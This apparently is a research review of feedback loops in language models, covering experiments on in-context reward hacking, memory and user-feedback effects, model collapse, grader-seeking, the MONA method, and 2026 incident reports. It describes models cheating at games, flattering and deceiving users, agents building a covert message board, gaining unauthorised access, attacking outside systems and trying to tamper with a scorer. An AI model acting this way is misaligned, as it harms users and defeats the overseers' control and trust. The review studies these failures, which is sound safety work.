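A platform would need about a year and several regions of users to isolate the effect of retraining its recommender. Researchers who study a language model can compare two copies of it, only one of which receives the results of its own earlier outputs. Those outputs can return to the model in the text of the current session, in files it reads in later sessions, or in its training data. An effect that depends on the session text ends with the session, but an effect of training may persist through every later version.

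### Within a session

A language model bases each answer on its context, the text it is currently processing. In a long session the context includes the model's own earlier outputs and their results, so its behaviour can shift while its parameters stay fixed. In an early demonstration in 2024, Alexander Pan and co-authors had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite tweets to raise engagement. The tweets became more engaging, as judged by simulated readers, but also more toxic. In another task, an agent built on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to finish its job. The team called such behaviour in-context reward hacking.

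Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, define it by two ratings of everything the agent has done up to step *t*, one for helpfulness (R_h) and one for safety (R_s). In-context reward hacking occurs when

R_h(t) > R_h(1) and R_s(t) < R_s(1)

Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet task on four models released between 2022 and 2024. Toxicity trended upwards in 55 per cent of runs with GPT-3.5, 76 per cent with GPT-4, 69 per cent with Qwen2.5-72B and 85 per cent with Llama-3.1-405B. Chance alone would produce an upward trend in about half the runs, so the GPT-3.5 figure alone is weak evidence, but the average trend was significantly upward for all four models. An instruction to put safety ahead of the goal reduced the figure to 35 per cent for Qwen but only to 70 per cent for GPT-4. The researchers' own remedy, in which the model lists safety constraints before it starts and then combines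 and revises several candidate answers, reduced GPT-4's figure to 37 per cent.

A session can also change the judge. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, a separate team led by Jane Pan (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had one model act as both author and judge of 23 college application essays. Over five rounds, the judge scored each essay out of 10 and suggested improvements, and the author revised it. Three people then rated each version, and nobody rated two versions from the same series of revisions.

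With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high while the human ratings fell in the last round. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the conversation had made the judge more lenient. The gap between judge and human scores became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different amounts of the history, even if one of them saw more of it than before. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but less, and people thought its later essays were improving. The judge's growing leniency is a small, unrequested change in oversight conditions, and a developer could avoid much of it by giving the judge a fresh context.

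In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 and 2026 on games and puzzles inside a simulated file system that offered illegitimate ways to win. Software recorded each time a model used one. In one experiment, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 sessions of ten Wordle games, with all earlier games in the context. The models often played several games before first cheating by reading the solution, and after that they almost always cheated again.

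Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive". A simpler explanation is that the model has learned where the solution is. Sessions with one cheat also come disproportionately from the models most inclined to cheat. Researchers could test these explanations by removing the first cheat from the context and leaving only the location of the solution.

Reading a solution exploits the environment without changing it, but in the two-player games a model could also alter text that its opponent would read. Seven of the 12 models never did so, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 31 per cent of sessions. In single-player games, an explicit ban on hacking made it rarer but did not eliminate it.

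Coding agents often work in a loop of this kind, repeatedly revising a program and measuring the result. An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026) found that 73.8 per cent of such runs on one benchmark, and 46.8 per cent on another, raised the measured score without improving performance on the real task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in simple grid worlds, where training models directly on the visible reward raised that reward but did not improve performance on the hidden safety goal, and sometimes worsened it.

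### Stored memory and tools

Many agents save lessons from finished tasks and retrieve the relevant ones later. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, asked whether harmless lessons could make an agent less safe. Without changing the models' parameters, they let agents built on seven models accumulate experience only from benign tasks, such as navigating websites or doing simulated housework, and then gave them harmful requests.

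All seven became more likely to carry out the harmful requests. To check that a longer prompt was not the cause, the team removed the retrieved lessons and lengthened the instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests that agents carried out:

| Model | No stored experience | Stored experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
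| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The last column nearly matches the first, which is good evidence that the content of the lessons caused the change. It also serves as the erasure test for memory, because most of the old behaviour returns when the notes are removed. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more lessons at a time. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

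Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to lessons that describe how to get things done but not when to stop. But in their analysis of harmful household requests that an agent carried out only with memory, between 18 and 39 per cent of the changes, depending on the model, came mainly from lessons that corrected the format of the agent's output. Without memory, formatting errors had stopped the agent from carrying out these requests. Some of the loss of safety therefore came from greater competence, and any improvement to the agent might have had the same effect.

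Adding lessons about refusing harmful requests kept the harm down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, report a larger change. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4 per cent of harmful coding requests. After three rounds of summarising strategies from ordinary software tasks, it refused 54.4 per cent. The share of requests in which it succeeded in doing harm rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, so many of the attempts it no longer refused failed.

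The team also gave agents memories in which some action had earned good feedback. A customer-service agent, for instance, might remember that its refunds had pleased customers. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models repeated the action where it harmed the user or the business, such as by offering a refund that nobody had requested. The researchers wrote most of these memories themselves, so the main result shows how agents respond to skewed memories, not how often they would form them. However, the researchers saw similar behaviour in simulated conversations where the memories built up without their input.

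Tools can last as long as notes and spread more easily, because other agents can run them. Shao and colleagues found that agents created and reused tools with potential security flaws in over 76 per cent of cases. A flawed tool in a shared library resembles ecological inheritance fairly closely, because agents that did not make the tool inherit its flaw.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which agents' record of past rewards changed how they worked. The agents could solve maths problems directly, which deducted 0.2 from their reward, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool usually lowered the net reward by 0.5 on easy problems, but on hard ones it was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The team trained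 a small Qwen model to use the tool. After five rounds of easy problems, the model used it on 17 per cent of hard problems, down from 57 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

Because the researchers chose the easy problems, that agent was not constructing its own niche. In the team's other experiment, the agents' choices did create the conditions that shaped their later choices. Eight agents repeatedly decided whether to collude, and each saw what all the others had done and earned. Collusion benefited the colluders only if enough agents joined in. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes made collusion more common in later rounds, even among agents trained against it. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged it.

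### Development or evolution

Most of these changes resemble development, which happens to an individual during its life, more than evolution, which happens to a population. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) divides an agent into its parameters, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it performs tasks and passes work to other agents). In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, only the memory grew. No agent left more copies than another, and without its notes an agent returned roughly to where it began. An animal that becomes bolder after a run of easy meals changes in much the same way.

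According to the survey, an agent that scores its updates and keeps only some of them can retain unsafe ones if the scoring leaves out relevant safety constraints. If a company gave every agent the notes of whichever one had completed the most tasks, and counted refusals as incomplete tasks, notes that discouraged refusals would tend to spread among its agents. The population of notes would evolve while the agents' parameters stayed the same. None of these memory experiments tested this scenario.

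### Training on user feedback

Once developers train on the results of a model's behaviour, deleting files no longer reverses the change. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with users simulated by other language models, the users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the team trained the chatbot on those ratings.

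Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to do whatever earned approval. It encouraged users who wanted to harm themselves or others, agreed with extreme political opinions, and told customers that failed bookings had gone through. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

Much of this was adaptation to users as they already were, but in one setting the chatbot also changed them. The simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users tried the harmful activity. Within the simulation, this meets all three parts of the test: the chatbot changed its users, the changed users gave higher ratings, and training on those ratings made the persuasion more common. But Williams and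 colleagues acknowledge that the setting is unrealistic, because they wrote the rule that harmful actions led to good experiences and higher ratings.

The most worrying result came from a less extreme assumption, in which the team made only 2 per cent of users in the therapy conversations reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave harmful advice almost exclusively to them, so an average over all users would have missed the harm. It also scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

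Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, reduced harm only slightly but improved the benchmark scores. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but then learned to talk customers out of booking.

The experiment involved no real users, but Williams and colleagues point to a study with real people by Wen and co-authors, which found that training on human ratings can lead models to mislead their raters. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar trade-off with simulated audiences. Training raised sales by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. In mock elections, votes rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6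 per cent. These are relative changes, so the last figure could mean a rise from 1 false post in 100 to almost 3, or from 10 to almost 29.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a comparable process with real users. Its developers repeatedly optimised chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. Engagement trended upwards over nine months, while violations of instructions fell by 78 per cent. The developers report that later rounds fixed temporary problems such as false refusals, a preachy tone and too many emojis. This is evidence that developers can correct side effects they measure. However, reviewers can easily spot emojis, and they might not notice a habit that a chatbot shows with only one user in 50.

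*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces flattery through every saved version of models with fully open training. It attributes most of the flattery to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and to supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates selected answers. Both stages come before training on people's preferences, so a chatbot's flattery does not necessarily come from user feedback. Researchers therefore need to measure a model's flattery before a feedback loop begins if they want to attribute it to the loop.

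### Training on model-written data

Model outputs can also become training data for later models. If each generation trains only on the previous one's outputs, the models usually gradually lose quality and variety, an effect called model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Shumailov and co-authors that rare events disappear from the data and the model's behaviour narrows.

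Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare bird. A sample of 1,000 documents has a 37 per cent chance of containing no mention of it. If the next model learns about birds only from such a sample, it may never mention this one, and neither will its successors. The process resembles genetic drift and requires no selection. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes two other errors that add to sampling error. The model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may also fail to find the best version the model can represent.

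*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a lower limit on the damage for data that follow a bell curve. After *T* generations of complete replacement, the expected distance between the model's distribution and the original is at least

1 − exp(−T²d/(128πn))

where *d* is the effective number of dimensions, *n* is the smallest sample size, 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. If *d* is 100 and *n* is 1,000, the minimum is about 0.02 after ten generations, 0.46 after 50 and 0.92 after 100. The damage is hard to see at first and then accelerates.

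The result is milder when model-written text accumulates beside the human text, because the document about the bird stays in the collection and later models can still learn from it. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Both results can hold, because a little human text can prevent endless deterioration even when a little synthetic text limits how much a model gains from a larger data set.

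The type of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training at large scale. Mixing natural text with model-rephrased text caused no visible degradation, but model-written textbook-style text produced patterns resembling collapse. These results may not hold over repeated rounds, but they show that synthetic text does not always quickly ruin a large model.

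People add selection when they choose which outputs to keep. As an illustration, suppose a model writes in two styles equally often. People see two outputs at a time, keep one, and choose style A 60 per cent of the time when the styles differ. If *p* is the share of style A, the next model, trained only on the kept outputs, has

p′ = p² + 1.2p(1 − p)

Style A rises from 50 to 55 per cent in one round, passes 90 per cent in round 11 and eventually displaces the other style, even though 40 per cent of choices favour that other style. If a fifth of each training set is human text with equal amounts of both styles, style A settles at about 68 per cent. Human choice can therefore maintain quality while reducing variety, and a fixed share of human text limits the loss of variety.

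Software can also do the selecting. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) presents a procedure that picks new examples to target the current model's weaknesses, gets verified answers from a strong labeller, and adds the answered examples to all the earlier data. Each new model starts from the same original parameters, so successive models inherit only the data, which corresponds to ecological inheritance without genetic inheritance.

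*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) examines social bias in models trained on synthetic biographies and includes a control trained just as often on human text. Shao and colleagues' self-training experiments lack a control, which makes them harder to interpret. They found that models that wrote and solved their own coding exercises became steadily less safe over 200 training steps. But ordinary coding exercises might have had the same effect, so comparing the models before and after training cannot show that their choice of exercises caused the decline.

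### Does training produce a motive to change the signal?

Model collapse and flattery can both occur in a model that has no representation of its training process. A reward seeker, which acts on what it predicts will earn reward, might have an incentive to interfere with that process. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for such a model. An attempt by vigji to replicate their work on Olmo 3 was unsuccessful.

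A model that serves its grader and one that serves its users behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. The team therefore separated the two. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides which implied that the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. If *R* is how often a copy uses style *f*, the measure is

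Δ = logit R(grader favours *f*) − logit R(users favour *f*)

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers put the information in training documents because a capable model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right target in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks it rated the model trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader.

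They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the versions sided with the grader more as training went on. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and European law, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

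Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The documents set a grader that rewarded finishing the task against leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

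The early version had about twice the odds of breaking its promise under the first belief than under the second, and the late version had 68 times the odds. The late version broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the first belief did not change its behaviour, while the second made it honest. A developer who saw only the honest behaviour could easily misjudge the reason for it.

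Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it has learned about its grader. Such a model would have an incentive to influence the grader if it could, as the formal work on reward tampering predicts. But the models in these experiments had no chance to change the grader, so the results are evidence of a possible incentive to tamper, not of tampering itself. Williams and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Denison and co-authors that looked for tampering more directly.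 It found that models could progress from flattery to altering their own reward, but only very rarely and after a training sequence designed to encourage it.

The o3 evidence also comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The team revised the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a null result on another model, or any failed replication, could mean either that the model ignores its grader or that the documents did not work.

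### Rewarding only the next step

Developers can try to remove the incentive instead of detecting the motive. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, while an overseer adds a judgement of how useful that step will be later. (The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.) An ordinary agent chooses its action to maximise

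reward now + expected future rewards

and a MONA agent to maximise

reward now + overseer's approval now

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and receives a reward after each step. The second reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. With invented numbers, easy and thorough tests might both earn 0.9 in the first step, but easy tests lead to 1.0 in the second and thorough tests to 0.6. Ordinary training reinforces easy tests because their rewards total 1.9 rather than 1.5. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, which is 0.9 either way, so the agent has no incentive to make the tests easy.

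The team ran this experiment ten times with each method, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training produced easy tests and high measured reward, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA produced lower measured reward but better programs. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

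In a second experiment, an agent summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor did not detect. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without knowing nationality. In a third experiment, set in a simple grid world, agents that planned far enough ahead interfered with the sensor that determined their reward, while the MONA agent did not.

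MONA works for much the same reason as context swapping. An agent can still change its later conditions, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. For this to hold, the overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens next. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the loan agent again learned to pass on applicants' nationality.

MONA does not prevent misbehaviour that is rewarded within one step, such as flattery or a program that simply returns the expected test answers. It also reduces performance, because an agent can learn a long-term strategy only if the overseer sees the value of each step. The agent would probably never learn a move like AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss of performance too great for the systems of early 2025 and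 proposed MONA for more capable ones.

Its guarantee also covers only the training of a single agent. If a developer trained 20 agents this way and released the one that performed best in use, outcomes would again influence selection, as they did when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop to their short-sighted learners.

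## Incidents and developer reports

When a released model misbehaves, its developer usually has no control group and has to search its logs and training data for the cause. Developers sometimes publish what they find. These reports cover full-scale systems that outside researchers can't experiment on, but the developers usually have to infer at least one step in the feedback loop between the model and its environment.

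### The goblin loop

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher asked it to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a single reward.

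The numbers did not look alarming until GPT-5.4, when they rose further. Most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could choose. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

OpenAI then compared answers that models had given to the same training task with and without the two words. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to score answers containing the words higher in 76.2 per cent of the data sets. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness but unintentionally favoured mentions of goblins too, much as following hints accompanied correct answers in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

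The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt asked for that personality, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so a habit learned in one setting can spread to the other. That spread does not require a feedback loop. The loop begins when developers reuse the model's answers as examples for a later model to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes five steps:

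| Step | What OpenAI observed | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI had built a reward for it | Nothing |
| Some rewarded answers contain the tic | The reward favoured creature words in most data sets | Nothing |
| The tic becomes more common in training | Mentions rose with and without the Nerdy prompt | That this reward caused the whole rise |
| Model-written answers become fine-tuning examples | GPT-5.5's examples included many goblins and gremlins | How many of those examples earlier models had written |
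| The next model uses the tic more | GPT-5.5 did so more than GPT-5.4, even without Nerdy | That the examples caused the increase |

Under the three-part test, the earlier models are the constructors and GPT-5.5 is the recipient. The earlier models' answers changed the fine-tuning data, although OpenAI's staff added them, and fine-tuning on changed data changes the training signal almost by definition. The least certain part is what caused GPT-5.5's behaviour. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the biased reward, so it may have acquired the habit directly from that reward rather than by imitating old answers.

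OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it made both changes, OpenAI couldn't tell which one had worked if a successor model didn't mention goblins. To find out, it would have to train one copy with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered.

When answers are reused as training data, a word becomes more common only if something favours it at some step. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions goblins, and a random sample of answers becomes the next model's training data. The next model should mention goblins about as often. But if the selection keeps goblin answers at twice the rate of others, their share nearly doubles each round and reaches about 3 per cent after five rounds. In its audit, OpenAI identified a plausible reason the word was favoured.

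This is still the clearest candidate for a complete loop in a deployed language model. Training reinforced the use of the word, but it reached a later model's data by accident, and nothing suggests that any model mentioned goblins to influence its successors. The examples also outlasted the Nerdy personality that produced them, which OpenAI retired in mid-March 2026. Mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers but returned with GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to Codex, its coding agent.

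### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

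OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher overall as long as the ratings have less than about 43 per cent of the weight. Above that, training favours flattery, even though neither signal has changed.

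The new behaviour is well documented, but its cause is less certain. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may have contributed when combined. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The case does not clearly meet the first part of the test, because OpenAI, not ChatGPT, added the ratings to the reward. ChatGPT would count as a constructor if its earlier answers had changed how people rated later ones, for instance by getting them used to praise. OpenAI presents no evidence of this. People may have liked agreement all along. In that case, the model adapted to its users without changing them, as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments mostly did.

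OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update largely because a small group of users had tried it and liked it. User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it, so a flaw that users liked could pass both stages. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. After the launch, people noticed the fault within days, and OpenAI reversed the update.

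### OpenAI's agents and their message board

The goblin and GPT-4o cases concern the training signal, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents also tried to change their oversight conditions. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file that it could not reach. It left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents to upload the file. OpenAI had not enabled communication between these agents, but others found the notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By late May, agents were using information from the board to gain unauthorised internet access.

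One team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. The managers who dealt with an outage of the store in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. They closed the known security holes and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board. On 8 July, agents taking a cybersecurity test built a new board by a different method.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the model behind those agents had been in training while the first board existed. Erasing the board removed the ecological inheritance but not anything the model had learned from it. The quick return of the behaviour suggests that some of the inheritance was in the model's parameters, but a capable model given an impossible task might have thought of a message board anyway. A copy trained without access to the first board would have provided a comparison.

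METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the following days. The independent evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

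Within hours the agents had found a shortcut to the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. They therefore looked for ways to alter the record, tamper with the scorer or substitute an easier target. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check how they had obtained their answers, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that their efforts did not improve their scores.

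The agents wrote about the scorer at length and tried one method after another to get the same result, which is good evidence that they were pursuing a goal and not just producing a side effect. But some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left without taking part.

It is less clear how much the agents affected their own oversight. METR found falsified passages, all small in scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts the company observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received. The two findings may concern different records or different sets of runs.

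On 19 July, agents based on another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. These agents inherited an environment changed by a different model, without needing a shared training run. They then took administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers and obtained access tokens for the service that stores its secrets.

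### Whether altered results reached training

The July attack took place during evaluations, which measure a model without adjusting its parameters. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations within about a day of the alert on 19 July. On 25 July, OpenAI halted training of the model most responsible and of models derived from it. There is no public evidence that a result altered in July became a training signal.

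Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after the early July outage, whereas OpenAI's own reports say it resumed cybersecurity evaluations. If training was also under way, it could have overlapped with the second board for almost two weeks.

The training runs of May and June are a stronger candidate for a loop. OpenAI later had language models search the written reasoning from those runs for misbehaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. During one of the runs, agents increasingly probed their surroundings in this way. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious forms, such as sharing data with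 other agents, rose sharply.

By the three-part test, the agents changed their training environment by leaving notes. Some agents that found these notes realised they could collaborate, and OpenAI says training then reinforced the use of improvised channels. The model's behaviour changed too, but evidence that the notes caused the rise in serious communication is missing. OpenAI thinks the habit started in other exercises, where agents had an official tool for working together and gained from using it. More skilful agents might also have shared more data without earlier notes. OpenAI could test whether the notes caused the rise by repeating part of the run and erasing the shared store after every task.

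OpenAI's explanation would also account for why agents helped each other, which the notes alone do not explain. Training can easily reinforce asking for a file, because the benefit arrives before the task ends. But if training rewards each agent only for its own task, it should discourage supplying a file to another agent. METR nevertheless found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In the official exercises, agents worked on parts of a shared task, so helping could be rewarded. The July agents may have carried a habit from those exercises into a setting where it was no longer rewarded.

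The July agents did change the conditions for later models in one respect, though not to their own advantage. OpenAI locked away the weights (parameters) of the model most responsible, began to require monitoring of written reasoning in more of its training and evaluations, and started building exercises to teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. In niche construction terms, this resembles the white pine's shade. To show that the loop is complete, OpenAI would need evidence that the new exercises changed how later models behave.

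### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

A system can seriously damage its surroundings without affecting its own training. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. All four occurred during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left access on. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

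These incidents meet only the first part of the test. Claude changed outside systems, but Anthropic's report gives no sign that those changes affected the data or rewards in its training. Each run involved a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done. Anthropic has since changed its monitoring and tests, so the incidents did influence the oversight of later models, but through people's decisions rather than through the systems Claude altered.

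Anthropic also looked for a cause in training. Claude tended to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Examples appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the idea that the training rewarded this behaviour. The misbehaviour OpenAI measured, by contrast, did increase. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

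The assessment also corrected an inference Anthropic had made in July, that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. Claude had repeatedly stated this belief in its written reasoning. Researchers later restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence to make the internet look more real. Claude became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These results contradicted the inference that the belief had caused the attacks.

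Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because Claude's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Claude had not tampered with a monitor, but when a monitor relies on a model's explanations, the model produces part of the evidence used to judge it.

### Limits of case reports

Developers can report only the cases they notice. Mentions of goblins were easy to notice and count. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were mentioned too often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A gradual change in how a model weighs evidence would be much harder to spot. Searches can also miss serious incidents. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four break-ins, which staff found while preparing material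 for METR. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The number of published cases is therefore weak evidence of how common feedback loops are.

Companies also control much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI set the period that METR could investigate and could redact non-public information, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. The training runs of May and June, which provide the best evidence for a loop, were outside the investigation's scope, so that evidence comes from OpenAI alone. METR also writes that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

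Another difficulty is the amount of material. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI's figures for misbehaviour during training also depend on automated readers, which it had improved with hindsight to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in July. These readers can miss anything a model does not write down.

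The most important gap is the lack of comparisons, because a rise in some behaviour during training, or from one model to the next, has many possible causes. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and says that it would also help to run ablation tests, which remove part of the training data and measure how the resulting model differs. Repeating a full training run this way would be expensive, but a developer could restart from a saved version and repeat only the relevant part. Anthropic has made one comparison of this general kind. It added alignment exercises to reinforcement learning and found that they reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.
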